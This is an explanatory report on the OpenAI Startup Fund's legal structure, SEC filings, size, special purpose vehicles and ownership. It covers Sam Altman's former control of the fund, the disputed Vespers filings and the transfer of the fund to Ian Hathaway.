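# The OpenAI Startup Fund: legal structure, ownership, size and SEC filings

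## How the fund is built and what its filings disclose

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a San Francisco venture capital fund that invests in young companies working with artificial intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called it a "corporate venture fund", but federal securities filings named him as the owner, as Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported. Neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit foundation legally owned it. OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary, and a filing in March 2024 replaced Altman with Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch, according to Quartz.

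Accounts of the launch date differ, mostly because the fund was set up in stages. The Information, a technology news site, says the fund launched in May 2021 with $100 million from Microsoft and other investors. The legal entities followed in July, if the date is right in Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous online dossier of company records. The first investors signed up in October, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a summary of the filings by the venture capital database VCBeast, which is probably why Axios puts the launch in late 2021.

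*OpenAI Startup Fund Research*, by F4 Fund, gives the OpenAI fund's stated purpose as helping AI companies have "a profound, positive impact on the world". Early holdings included Descript, which makes a video editor, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The Information also saw a commercial reason for the investments, which could tie a generation of start-ups to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud services. F4 Fund reports that the OpenAI fund does not require companies to build on OpenAI's software, but a start-up with early access to OpenAI's models has a reason to use them.

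### The fund's legal parts

A venture fund in the United States is usually a limited partnership, with the investors as limited partners. Each investor promises a sum, called a commitment, and pays it in over several years as the fund requests it. Limited partners take no part in choosing investments, and in return they can lose only the money they have put in or promised. A general partner runs the partnership, decides what it buys and sells, and is liable for its debts, so it is nearly always a limited liability company rather than a person. A management company employs the staff, advises the fund and collects a yearly fee, commonly around 2% of commitments. The people behind the general partner usually also receive carried interest, a share of the fund's profits, commonly around 20%.

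The OpenAI Startup Fund has a separate entity for each of these roles. OpenAI's lawyers gave the exact legal names in OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court paper in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI:

- OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P. (Fund I) is the limited partnership. It takes in the investors' money and holds the stakes in start-ups.
- OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, L.L.C. is the general partner of Fund I.
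- OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC is the management company.

The court paper lists these entities as defendants without describing their roles, which can be inferred from their names and the securities filings. Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an article in a corporate governance newsletter, describes the general partner in the usual way, as the entity that runs Fund I day to day and bears its liabilities. The defendants also include four partnerships with "SPV" in their names, each with its own general partner. These special purpose vehicles pool money for particular investments outside the main fund. Another defendant, OpenAI GP, L.L.C., is part of OpenAI's own corporate structure and, despite its name, has no role in running the fund.

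The phrase "the owner of the fund" is ambiguous because three entities are involved. The limited partners have a claim on most of the money, but whoever controls the general partner decides what happens to it. The management company also has owners, who may be different people. Altman could therefore legally own the entities that ran the fund without having invested in it, and this did not make him the owner of the investors' money.

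### How it differs from a corporate venture fund

In an ordinary corporate venture fund, one company fills nearly all of these roles. It owns the general partner or invests directly without a partnership. It supplies most or all of the money, its employees pick the investments, and it records the gains and losses in its own accounts. For example, Google's parent, Alphabet, is the only limited partner in its venture arm, GV. If the executive in charge leaves, the company appoints a replacement and the fund's ownership does not change.

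People at OpenAI evidently thought of the fund as theirs. According to Nongaap, the fund's general partner used OpenAI's San Francisco address before April 2023 and again from that August. *OpenAI Startup Fund*, in the Everything Startups database, lists an OpenAI email address for Hathaway. OpenAI also led the search for a more experienced investor to run the fund. Its representatives told several venture capitalists about the search and about plans for a much larger second fund, according to Clark's *Who Could Lead OpenAI’s VC Fund?*

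*OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* reports the fund's statement that OpenAI is not an investor and that the capital came from Microsoft and "other OpenAI partners". (This describes Fund I and its early vehicles; VCBeast records a second fund in August 2026.) Axios notes that outside limited partners are unusual in a corporate venture fund but not unique. It is much stranger for the chief executive to own the fund personally, as Altman did. A company that owns its fund's general partner has the right to replace the manager, but OpenAI had to rely on whatever contracts it had with Altman, or on his goodwill.

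### Form D

Most of what outsiders know about the fund's size and management comes from two forms filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Both are self-reported, and the SEC does not routinely check the figures before publication.

Form D records a private fundraising. An issuer that sells securities to the public normally has to register the sale and publish a prospectus. An issuer that sells privately can avoid this, and files a short notice instead. The notice is due within 15 days of the first sale, which means the day on which the first investor becomes irrevocably committed, whether or not any money has moved. Each vehicle files its own form, so Fund I and the special purpose vehicles have separate ones. The fields that matter here are these:

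- Related persons. The issuer names its executive officers, directors and promoters, or the people who do the equivalent jobs. Altman was the only person on Fund I's 2021 form, according to VCBeast, and Nongaap reports that an amended form of 24 May 2023 gave his title as "Manager of the General Partner". This is information about control. Form D has had no field for large owners since the SEC dropped it in 2008.
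- Amounts. The issuer gives the size of the offering, the amount sold and the amount left to sell. For a venture fund "sold" normally means committed, so the figure can run well ahead of the cash in the bank. Fund I reported $175.25 million sold by May 2023.
- Investors. The issuer gives a number and no names. *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* (2024) could therefore report that one special purpose vehicle had two investors, but not who they were.
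- Exemptions. The issuer states which legal exemptions it relies on, and these limit who may invest. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) index page for the first special purpose vehicle shows a claim under Section 3(c)(7) of the Investment Company Act, which in general restricts a fund to "qualified purchasers". For an individual, that means at least $5 million in investments.
- Payments to insiders. The issuer estimates how much of the money raised will go to the related persons it has named. Venture funds often enter zero here and add a note that the manager will receive fees under the fund's private documents, so a zero is weak evidence that nobody gets paid.

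An issuer amends Form D to correct a material mistake, to report certain changes, and once a year while the offering continues. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) page for the second special purpose vehicle's original notice is dated 25 April 2024, and the SEC's *Form D/A* (2024) page for its amendment, under the same file number, is dated 20 November 2024. The total in the original notice may therefore be out of date. The duty to amend ends once the offering closes, so a fund that later changes managers or loses half its value does not have to report it on Form D.

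### Form ADV

The management company files Form ADV as the fund's adviser. It updates the form within 90 days of the end of each financial year, and sooner if certain facts change. Form ADV therefore covers the state of the fund after fundraising ends, which Form D does not.

For each private fund it advises, the adviser names the general partner and gives the fund's type, gross asset value (the value of its assets before subtracting debts), approximate number of beneficial owners, and the percentage of the fund that the adviser and its related persons own. That percentage is the closest either form comes to showing whether insiders have their own money in the fund, but it is a combined figure that does not identify any of them.

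Schedule A of the form names the direct owners and executive officers of the adviser, OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC. It does not list the owners of Fund I's assets. Owning all of the management company does not by itself give a person a share in Descript or Harvey, or a right to the fund's profits. Carried interest is usually paid through the general partner or a related entity, under agreements that Schedule A does not cover.

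Schedule A also gives each person's ownership only as a letter code for a range: under 5%, 5 to 10%, 10 to 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75%, or 75% or more. A separate column shows whether the person has control, since an elected manager can direct a company without owning any of it. If an owner is itself a company, Schedule B lists anyone further up the chain who holds at least 25%. Schedule B is relevant to the fund because the fund's adviser has had an entity among its owners. FINTRX's *OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC*, a commercial database entry, describes the owners as "a domestic entity and an individual" without naming them.

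The two forms can also give very different investor counts. Nongaap found 14 investors on Fund I's Form D of May 2023 and 742 beneficial owners on the Form ADV for the same spring. One investor on Form D may be a partnership with hundreds of people behind it, and an adviser that counts those people will report a much larger number. But Ithildin reports that Fund I relied on Section 3(c)(1), an exemption that limits a fund of this size to 100 beneficial owners, far fewer than 742. One of these second-hand reports may be wrong, or the adviser may have counted on some other basis, so the 742 figure is poor evidence until someone explains it.

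How much the management company has to disclose depends on whether it is a registered adviser or an exempt reporting adviser. A registered adviser completes the whole form and publishes a brochure describing its fees and conflicts of interest, while an exempt reporting adviser answers only some of the questions and publishes no brochure. FINTRX lists the company as "registered since" 20 December 2021, and Altss' *OpenAI Startup Fund* calls it "SEC-registered". These labels are weak evidence of its status, because a database can apply "registered" to any firm that has a record in the SEC's system. The form itself has separate lines for a registered adviser's SEC file number and an exempt reporting adviser's.

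The circumstances suggest that the adviser is exempt from registration. Federal law exempts an adviser whose only clients are venture capital funds, regardless of the funds' size. The timing also fits, because an exempt adviser has 60 days after starting business to make its first filing, while one that needs to register must do so before it starts. The date in FINTRX is 52 days after 29 October 2021, which Nongaap gives as the start of Fund I's fundraising. This isn't conclusive, since an adviser can register by choice. The file number would settle the question, because the SEC gives registered advisers numbers beginning with 801 and exempt reporting advisers numbers beginning with 802.

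### What stays private

Neither form includes the limited partnership agreement between the general partner and the investors, which would normally set the management fee, the split of profits, and the conditions under which investors can remove the general partner. The general partner's operating agreement would show who its members are and how they divide its earnings. Delaware, where the entities were formed, doesn't require either document to be public. A Delaware limited partnership's certificate names the general partner, but a limited liability company's certificate doesn't have to name any members.

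The limited partners' names also stay private unless someone chooses to disclose them. Microsoft's participation is public because the fund announced it. Neither form lists the start-ups that Fund I invested in, the prices it paid or the size of its stakes. Outsiders have compiled the list of start-ups from announcements and press reports.

Axios asked what would have happened to the fund if OpenAI's board had not reinstated Altman after firing him in November 2023, and whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping it. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract. Any such contract terms would most likely be in the partnership agreement, the operating agreement or a side letter between Altman and the company. An issuer or adviser can complete every field of Form D and Form ADV without disclosing those terms.

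## How much money the fund and its separate vehicles hold

Press reports have given three different sizes for the OpenAI Startup Fund, each correct for its date but measuring something different. OpenAI announced plans for a $100 million fund in 2021. Investors had committed $175.25 million by May 2023, and in early 2024 the management company reported a gross asset value of more than $325 million. These figures exclude six special purpose vehicles (SPVs) and a second fund that OpenAI reportedly launched in 2026.

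### From $100 million to $175.25 million

OpenAI announced the fund on 26 May 2021 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches $100M AI Startup Fund to Propel New Ideas in AI* (2021) described a $100 million fund, with money from Microsoft and other partners, that would back a small number of young companies in fields such as health care, climate change and education. Fund I probably did not exist until July and did not start raising money until October, so any promises Microsoft and the others had made by May were probably informal.

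OpenAI kept giving the fund's size as $100 million for well over a year, including on its web page *Investing in startups with big ideas about AI*, archived in October 2022. A larger figure came out on 24 May 2023, when Altman filed an amended Form D for Fund I. *OpenAI raises $175m in funding to invest in AI start-ups* (Gain, 2023) reported an offering of $175.25 million and 14 investors, an average of about $12.5 million each. Form D doesn't break down the total by investor, so Microsoft's share could be much larger. A later version of the web page, from the OpenAI Startup Fund, gives the fund's size as $175 million.

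The fund's May 2023 Form D amendment lists $175.25 million and a first-sale date of October 2021, but the date applies only to the first commitment. Issuers repeat the date of the first sale on later amendments, beside the updated total. This probably explains the common mistake of saying that the fund launched with $175 million. The Decoder gives that figure for the end of 2021, and TechCrunch's article *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* dates the whole $175.25 million to October 2021. OpenAI's October 2022 web page is only weak evidence against a $175 million launch, because companies often leave old numbers on their sites. The original Form D from 2021 would show how much investors had committed at the start.

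Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Raises $175 Million For Startup Investment Fund* (2023) contains two other errors. It says OpenAI would put the $100 million into the fund, but the money was to come from Microsoft and other partners. It also describes the $175 million as the fund's value, but Form D does not report what the fund's investments are worth.

### Gross asset value

In early 2024 Dan Primack of Axios reported that the fund's gross asset value, as listed on Form ADV, was over $325 million, about 85% more than its commitments the previous May. Gross asset value can include money that the fund has not yet invested or even received, so the fund's investments may not have risen by 85%.

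Under the SEC's rules, an adviser's assets under management include the market or fair value of a private fund's assets plus any uncalled commitments, which are money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Advisers normally value each fund on Form ADV in the same way. If investors had paid in $100 million of the $175.25 million they promised, the other $75.25 million would still count towards the $325 million, but the fund's actual assets would be worth about $250 million. If they had paid in everything, the fund's assets would be worth the full $325 million.

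The gain in dollars is the same in both cases. Write *A* for the value of the assets, *P* for the money paid in and *U* for the uncalled commitments:

gross asset value − total commitments = (*A* + *U*) − (*P* + *U*) = *A* − *P*

On these figures the gain, *A* − *P*, is about $150 million, however much of the money the fund had called. The percentage return would be about 150% if $100 million had been paid in, and about 85% if the full $175.25 million had been. If the adviser left uncalled commitments out of its figure, the gain would be $150 million or more.

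This calculation assumes that Fund I took no new commitments after May 2023, had no significant debt and had not yet returned much money to its investors. Borrowing would raise gross asset value, which does not subtract debt, and venture funds often borrow for short periods against their investors' commitments. At the usual 2% a year, management fees would have reduced Fund I's assets by about $3.5 million annually.

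Most of the gain was probably on paper. Shares in a private start-up have no market price, so a fund usually values them based on the company's latest funding round, and it may never be able to sell at that price.

The $325 million figure is also old, and most likely describes the end of 2023. By December 2024, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet*, venture capital firms were competing to invest in Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, which the fund had backed at the seed stage. One or two stakes like that could put the fund's current value far above $325 million. Later annual updates to Form ADV should have a newer figure.

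### Fourteen investors or 742 owners

The number of people with money in Fund I is much less clear than the amount. Nongaap's figure of 742 beneficial owners comes from a Form ADV dated 30 March 2023, but the amendment Altman filed eight weeks later listed 14 investors.

The details of Section 3(c)(1), the exemption that Fund I claims according to Ithildin, do not help explain the larger number. The usual limit is 100 owners. Congress set a limit of 250 for small venture capital funds, but a fund with $175.25 million is many times too large to use it. A company that invests in a fund generally counts as one owner, but if that company is itself a fund and holds 10% or more of the voting securities, the law counts its owners instead. A fund that goes over the limit without another exemption has to register as an investment company, as a mutual fund does. Section 3(c)(7), which the SPVs use,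 has no 100-owner limit.

Nongaap's theory for the 742 is that Fund I may have held shares in OpenAI itself, which gave many more people an interest in it. The theory relies partly on a class-action complaint of June 2023, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that some participants in Fund I had obtained a stake in OpenAI's operating partnership. They alleged this "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believed it but did not claim to know it first-hand. Nongaap calls the scenario "wild" and acknowledges that it may be wrong. None of this is evidence that Fund I held OpenAI shares, and the mismatch remains unexplained.

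The same article discusses a $441 million bond that insures the management company's staff pension plan against theft and fraud. The bond appears in a filing for the plan and is not a measure of the fund's size. Nongaap argues that such a large bond implies the plan holds a very valuable asset, but a typing error seems more likely because the plan had five participants and only $31,985 in assets.

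### The special purpose vehicles

The OpenAI fund's SPVs operate alongside Fund I, and a loss in one does not fall on investors who are only in another. *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* defines an SPV as a subsidiary that a parent company creates to isolate financial risk, which is the usual meaning in corporate finance but is misleading for a venture fund. Investors in an SPV often know exactly which company their money is for, while investors in a main fund commit money before knowing which companies the manager will choose.

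Venture funds most often raise SPVs when a company they have backed starts raising rounds too large for the fund to maintain its stake. Suppose Fund I owned 5% of a start-up that was about to sell $400 million of new shares. To keep its 5%, Fund I would have to buy $20 million of them, more than 11% of its total commitments. A fund's agreement with its investors often limits how much can go into one company, and by then the manager may have already spent or reserved most of the money. With an SPV, the manager can offer the deal to whoever wants more of it.

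SPVs can also benefit the manager because each one may pay its own fee and carried interest. A successful SPV can therefore earn its manager a share of the profit even if the main fund loses money. The terms of the OpenAI fund's SPVs are private.

The table shows what the filings and reports about them give for each vehicle.

| Vehicle | Form D filed | Amount reported | Later amount | Manager named |
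|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPV I | 2 February 2024 | $10 million | None reported | Ian Hathaway |
| SPV II | 25 April 2024 | $15 million | $25 million, probably in the amendment of 20 November 2024 | Ian Hathaway |
| SPV III | By 14 May 2024 | $5 million | None reported | Ian Hathaway |
| SPV IV | Between May and December 2024 | $29.9 million by December 2024 | $44.9 million, unconfirmed | Ian Hathaway |
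| SPV V | November or December 2024 | $44.3 million | None reported | Ian Hathaway |
| SPV VI | 5 August 2025 | $0 | None reported | Ian Hathaway |

The evidence is best for SPV II. A TechCrunch report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says that two unnamed investors put in $15 million on or around 19 April 2024, and that the form filed six days later named Hathaway. The anonymous Ithildin dossier reports the increase to $25 million. Its compiler had probably read the November amendment, because the dossier lists SPV II at 1960 Bryant Street. The SEC's index page gives that address for the amendment, while the SEC's page for the original notice gives 3180 18th Street.

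TechCrunch's total is also consistent with the $25 million figure. In December 2024, *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* put the total for the five vehicles at $114.2 million. Subtracting the other four vehicles' $10 million, $25 million, $5 million and $44.3 million leaves $29.9 million for SPV IV. Ithildin lists SPV IV at $44.9 million, exactly $15 million more, which could reflect a later amendment. If so, the SPVs have raised $129.2 million in all, but Ithildin is the only source for the extra $15 million.

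SPV III raised $5 million, again from two investors, in addition to SPV II's $15 million. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) calls the vehicle SPV II, although it also says that this was the fund's third SPV.

An issuer can file Form D before its first sale and mark this on the form, so the zero for SPV VI does not mean that the fundraising failed. Ithildin's figure covers only the initial filing, and investors may have committed money since.

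#### Who managed SPV I

If Ithildin is right, Hathaway was already running SPV I while Altman still legally owned the main fund. Ithildin reports that Hathaway signed the forms for all six SPVs and that Altman appears on none of them. The SEC's index page shows that SPV I filed on 2 February 2024, some weeks before the March filing that replaced Altman with Hathaway at the main fund. The claim that Hathaway signed for SPV I relies on Ithildin, because the index page does not list signatories and the press reports that name Hathaway concern SPV II and SPV III, which came after the transfer.

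Ithildin also says SPV I was formed on 5 December 2023, about two weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI, and infers that the SPVs were part of a reorganisation after his firing. The timing is consistent with this, but Fund I could have needed an SPV then anyway, because it was in its third year, when a venture fund's early companies often start to raise larger rounds.

Hathaway's title was "Managing Member of the General Partner" on SPV I and "Manager of the Managing Member of the General Partner" on the five later vehicles. The longer title implies that he manages each of those general partners through another company.

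#### What the SPVs bought

The filings do not identify the SPVs' investments. An OpenAI spokesman told TechCrunch that SPV V would "support a variety of existing portfolio companies" and also make new investments. He said SPVs let the fund invest in promising companies "opportunistically". This description makes SPV V sound more like a small additional fund than a vehicle for one deal, but it is too general to verify. *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* lists investments the fund made in 2024, including one in the sales software company Unify, but does not establish whether Fund I or an SPV paid for them.

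### Why the figures do not make one total

Adding Fund I's $175.25 million in commitments to its $325 million gross asset value would count the same money twice. The gross asset value already includes whatever the fund bought with its investors' money, and most likely any commitments they had not yet paid. The $325 million is therefore the figure to use for what the fund had, although it doesn't show how much investors promised.

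Adding Fund I's commitments to the amounts sold by the SPVs makes more sense, since both come from Form D. The total is $289.45 million on the December 2024 figures. Ithildin gets about $304.4 million by using the higher number for SPV IV. The sum is a fair estimate of what investors have promised to all the vehicles since 2021, but it includes some money twice if Fund I invested in its own SPVs, as main funds sometimes do. The investors' names would show whether it did, but they are private.

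Adding the SPVs' $114.2 million to the $325 million would not show what everything was worth in late 2024 either. The SPV figure is the amount investors committed, while the $325 million is a valuation, probably from before any of the SPVs had sold anything. A proper total would need valuations of every vehicle on the same date, which the management company's annual updates to Form ADV could supply.

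### The second fund

OpenAI had wanted a bigger fund for years. The plans its representatives described to venture capitalists probably date from 2023, because Nongaap dates the reports of OpenAI's search for a lead investor for the fund to the second quarter of that year. Meanwhile, the SPVs brought in the new money.

The CODEW's weekly *Startup Funding Watch* reported on 2 September 2026 that OpenAI had launched a second venture fund of $400 million. VCBeast dates the fund to August. At $400 million, it is more than twice the size of Fund I by commitments, and larger than Fund I and all the SPVs combined.

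The second fund differs from Fund I more in the source of its money than in the amount. According to The CODEW, all of it comes from OpenAI's own balance sheet. OpenAI put nothing into Fund I, whose investment gains and losses belong mainly to Microsoft and the other limited partners. As the only investor in the second fund, OpenAI would bear the losses and keep the gains, apart from any share it gives to the managers, which is much closer to how an ordinary corporate venture fund works.

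Like the $100 million of 2021, the $400 million is the announced size of a fund that may take years to invest. It will also be harder to track through securities filings, because OpenAI may have no reason to file a Form D if it is only moving its own money into its own fund.

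## Who legally owned and controlled the fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund's securities filings indicate that Sam Altman owned and controlled it from 2021 until March 2024. The evidence of ownership is in Form ADV, which covers the management company, and the evidence of control is mainly in Form D, which names the person in charge of the general partner.

### What Altman held

Axios and Nongaap both cite SEC filings for Altman's ownership, and Nongaap specifically cites Form ADV. Neither reports which ownership range Schedule A lists for him. Even the top range, 75% or more, wouldn't establish that he was the sole owner, because it would also include someone who owned 80% and had a partner.

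Altman very likely owned the fund, although neither form lists the owners of the general partner. OpenAI did not dispute that description when Axios asked about it, and a spokesperson explained why the company had "put it in Sam's name".

The filings are clearer about control than about ownership. A limited liability company has members, who own it, and can also have a manager, who runs it. Fund I's amended Form D of May 2023 lists Altman as the manager of the general partner. That role would normally let him buy or sell stakes on Fund I's behalf, whether or not he owned any of the general partner. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* reports that he raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions.

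Ian Hathaway evidently did a lot of the work. Quartz credits him with leading the investments in Harvey and in Speak, a language-learning app, and The Decoder says he had co-managed the fund since 2021. The accounts are consistent if Hathaway found and negotiated deals and Altman made the final decisions, but the agreements that would show how they divided the work are private.

OpenAI's tax returns are the best evidence that OpenAI itself did not own the fund. A US nonprofit files Form 990 every year and lists its related organisations, including those it controls, on Schedule R. Control of a partnership can mean holding more than half of the profits or capital, or serving as its general partner. If the nonprofit had run the fund through a subsidiary, it would have had to list the fund even if it had invested no money in it.

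OpenAI's *Form 990* returns list four related entities for 2022, six for 2023 and thirteen for 2024. The 2024 list includes small subsidiaries in Ireland and Singapore, but Fund I, its general partner and the management company are on none of the three lists. Altman signed the 2024 return under penalty of perjury in November 2025. The returns don't rule out a contract that gave OpenAI the right to take over the fund later, because Schedule R would not necessarily reveal one.

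### The Vespers filings

On 3 April 2023, according to Nongaap, someone filed papers with California's Secretary of State that listed a different manager, Vespers Inc., for Fund I's general partner. The filer had incorporated Vespers Inc. that same day, and the papers named a chief executive surnamed Vespers. A filing on 16 August removed both names.

OpenAI said that the named person does not exist and that the documents were "fabricated", Rafieyan (2024) reported in Business Insider. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not known about the filing until a journalist raised it in July 2023, according to Best of AI's *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024), a summary of the Business Insider report. The correction in August fits that account.

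An entry in a state business register mostly shows that somebody submitted a form. Nongaap itself cites reporting by Wired that many states do not fully check whether the people who sign incorporation papers are legitimate. The general partner is also a Delaware company, so its operating agreement determines who manages it, and a false entry in California would not have changed Altman's powers.

The SEC filings support this. Fund I's amended Form D named Altman as manager on 24 May 2023, when the California register still named Vespers Inc. The two records listed different managers for twelve weeks.

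Nongaap suggests that Vespers Inc. was a front company that the fund used for transactions Altman did not want linked to him, and that the fund no longer needed it by late May. This theory is unsupported, since none of the filings Nongaap cites shows Vespers Inc. buying, selling or signing anything for the fund. The argument depends largely on timing, because a large private sale of OpenAI shares took place that April, and on oddities such as an address in an affordable housing complex. It would also be strange to list a secret manager in a public register. Nongaap concedes that the whole theory may be imaginary.

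OpenAI's account requires fewer assumptions, but the company did not elaborate on how it knew the papers were fabricated, and Best of AI reports that OpenAI did not tell the authorities at the time. The motive is unknown.

SEC forms are also self-reported, so the episode is a reason for some caution about them. They are much more believable on Altman's ownership because OpenAI confirmed it.

### OpenAI's explanation

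OpenAI told Axios in February 2024 that it had wanted to start the fund quickly, that putting it in Altman's name was the easiest way to do so given OpenAI's structure, and that it had "always intended for this to be temporary". The dates support some of these claims better than others.

Speed is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the choice in 2021. OpenAI announced the fund in May, and its legal entities probably dated from July. Putting a company in one person's name avoids much of the discussion about which part of OpenAI should own it and who has to approve. But forming a Delaware company takes about as long whoever owns it, and the first investors did not commit money until October. Speed also does not explain why the name was Altman's rather than Hathaway's, since Hathaway was there from the launch too. Perhaps the investors wanted Altman because he had raised the money.

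The point about structure is harder to judge. OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled a partnership without owning most of it. In its tax return for 2022, the nonprofit said it controlled OpenAI's main operating business, then a limited partnership, "through control of its general partner". The nonprofit owned that general partner, OpenAI GP LLC. OpenAI could in principle have set up the fund's general partner the same way.

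OpenAI may have had good reasons not to. The same return describes steps the nonprofit took to protect its tax exemption, including terms that put its charitable purposes ahead of profits for the operating partnership's other participants. Outside investors in a venture fund usually expect the general partner to try to make them money. A general partner owned by a charity could have had trouble serving both the charity's purposes and the investors, and lawyers might have needed months to work out the terms. OpenAI has not said whether this was the problem, and it is only one possible reading of "our structure".

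The claim that Altman's ownership was temporary is the weakest part of the explanation. If his ownership began when the entities were formed, it lasted about 32 months. Kate Clark's report that OpenAI was looking for an established venture capitalist to run the fund is some evidence that the company planned a change, but OpenAI could have hired a new manager and left the ownership with Altman. He was still in charge when Fund I amended its Form D in May 2023, with $175.25 million committed.

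OpenAI gave Axios a further reason for the delay. It said it might need to re-examine its governance, which "should precede any changes to the fund", but that it had to establish a new board first. The timing of later events is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI announced three new directors and Altman's return to the board on 8 March 2024, and the filing that removed him from the fund came three weeks later. However, the filing also came six weeks after the Axios article, so publicity may have been as important as the new board.

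But the board's troubles can explain only the months after November 2023, and by then Altman had owned the fund for more than two years. If Ithildin is right that Hathaway signed the first SPV's Form D on 2 February 2024, the people running the fund were able to put a new vehicle under someone else before the new board was in place. None of this disproves OpenAI's account of its intentions in 2021. A document from that year with an end date or a named successor would be good evidence for that account, but OpenAI has not published one.

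### If Altman had stayed fired

OpenAI's board announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023. In its 2023 tax return, the nonprofit says his terms as director and chief executive ended on 19 November and he returned as chief executive on 29 November. Altman almost certainly still owned the fund during those ten days, when Emmett Shear was formally OpenAI's chief executive. Altman was the fund's legal owner when Axios reported on it the following February, and there is no sign that he had lost and then regained ownership.

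So he did not automatically lose the fund when he was dismissed, at least in those ten days. OpenAI's directors could vote to end his job, but they had no vote in a separate company that he owned unless he had agreed to give them one. Whether he could have kept the fund permanently depends on documents that are still private.

OpenAI and Altman could easily have signed a short contract requiring him to hand over the general partner and the management company, for a nominal price, if he left. OpenAI did not answer when Axios asked about a contract. This suggests that one may not have existed, because confirming it would have dealt with most of the criticism with no obvious downside. But companies often refuse to discuss contracts, so the lack of an answer is far from proof.

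Without a contract, OpenAI would have had three weaker options.

- It could have gone to court and argued that Altman was a nominee, meaning someone who holds property in his own name on behalf of someone else. OpenAI's later explanation describes an arrangement much like this. But it would have needed evidence of what the two sides had agreed in 2021, and a case could have taken years.
- It could have asked the limited partners to remove the general partner. Partnership agreements often allow this, usually for serious misconduct or with a large majority. Microsoft was the best-known limited partner, and on 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman was joining Microsoft. It is hard to imagine Microsoft voting him out of the fund that week.
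- It could have cut the fund off. The fund used OpenAI's name, and its start-ups could get early access to OpenAI's models. Losing these would have made it much less attractive to new companies, but Fund I would have kept its money and its existing stakes.

After being dismissed, Altman would also have owed duties to the fund's investors, so he could not have treated their money as his own. But he might have kept the power to decide which start-ups received the uninvested money, when to sell the fund's existing stakes, and how to use any votes that came with them. Some of the companies the fund had invested in were OpenAI's customers, and he could have been running a competitor to OpenAI.

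### What the directors knew

Nongaap quotes a New York Times report that some of OpenAI's directors "grew concerned" that Altman, while he owned the fund, was using it "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure". The tax returns show that the nonprofit's board oversaw OpenAI's businesses through a chain of companies that began with OpenAI GP LLC, and that the fund was not in the chain. Altman could therefore offer a start-up money and a connection to OpenAI through an entity that the board had no authority over.

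Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied to the programme that he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He cited an outside law firm's finding that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. He did not address whether the board had known who owned the fund.

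Toner's account is first-hand but has limits. She joined the board in September 2021, after the fund's entities had probably been formed, so she may not know what Altman told earlier directors. Directors could also have learned of his ownership from public filings, since Fund I's first Form D named him in 2021 and anyone could look up the management company's Form ADV. But most directors would expect a chief executive to tell them that he personally owned a fund with the company's name on it. Board minutes from 2021 could show whether Altman did.

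The nonprofit's procedures for catching conflicts of interest seem to have been light. In its returns for 2022 and 2023, it wrote only that the secretary reminded directors and officers of the conflicts policy each year and answered their questions. In its 2024 return, it described an annual disclosure form and oversight by the board's audit committee. The earlier descriptions may have left out details, but if they are complete, Altman may never have had to fill in a form that asked what he owned.

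Musk's lawsuit might have produced a sworn answer, since he had named the fund's entities as defendants. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). They also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including Stripe, Cerebras and Helion. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

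This answer was about his dismissal in general, and press coverage of the trial has not reported any testimony about who owned the fund. KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* that the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-making company, so the verdict does not show whether Toner is right.

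### The transfer to Ian Hathaway

The SEC filing that reported the end of Altman's ownership is dated 29 March 2024. It was probably the annual update to Form ADV, which was due the next day. If so, the date shows when the adviser reported the change, not necessarily when it happened. The transfer most likely happened between mid-February, when OpenAI was still describing changes to the fund as future plans, and the end of March.

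Reuters reported that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund, and Quartz reported that Hathaway would now manage it. OpenAI told Axios that the original general partner structure was "a temporary arrangement" and that the change "provides further clarity". It also repeated that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. The reference to the general partner suggests that Altman gave up his position there as well as his ownership of the management company.

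The transfer solved the problem of one person running both OpenAI and the fund. If OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive again, he would not take the fund with him. But control of Fund I had passed from one individual to another, not to OpenAI. The nonprofit's 2024 return, which covers the nine months after the transfer, still lists none of the fund's entities. OpenAI's influence over Hathaway, like its earlier influence over Altman, depended on private contracts and goodwill. Hathaway has much less power inside OpenAI than Altman, which probably makes it easier for the company to insist on its wishes.

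It is less clear who owns the management company now. Most reports of the transfer describe Hathaway as taking over management or legal control, which is not quite the same as ownership. FINTRX lists him as the company's contact and records two owners, an unnamed individual and an unnamed US entity. The individual is probably Hathaway. The entity could be his holding company, since his title on the later SPVs shows he manages their general partners through another company. It could also belong to OpenAI, if OpenAI has only a minority stake or bought in after 2024. Schedule A of the current Form ADV should name both owners.

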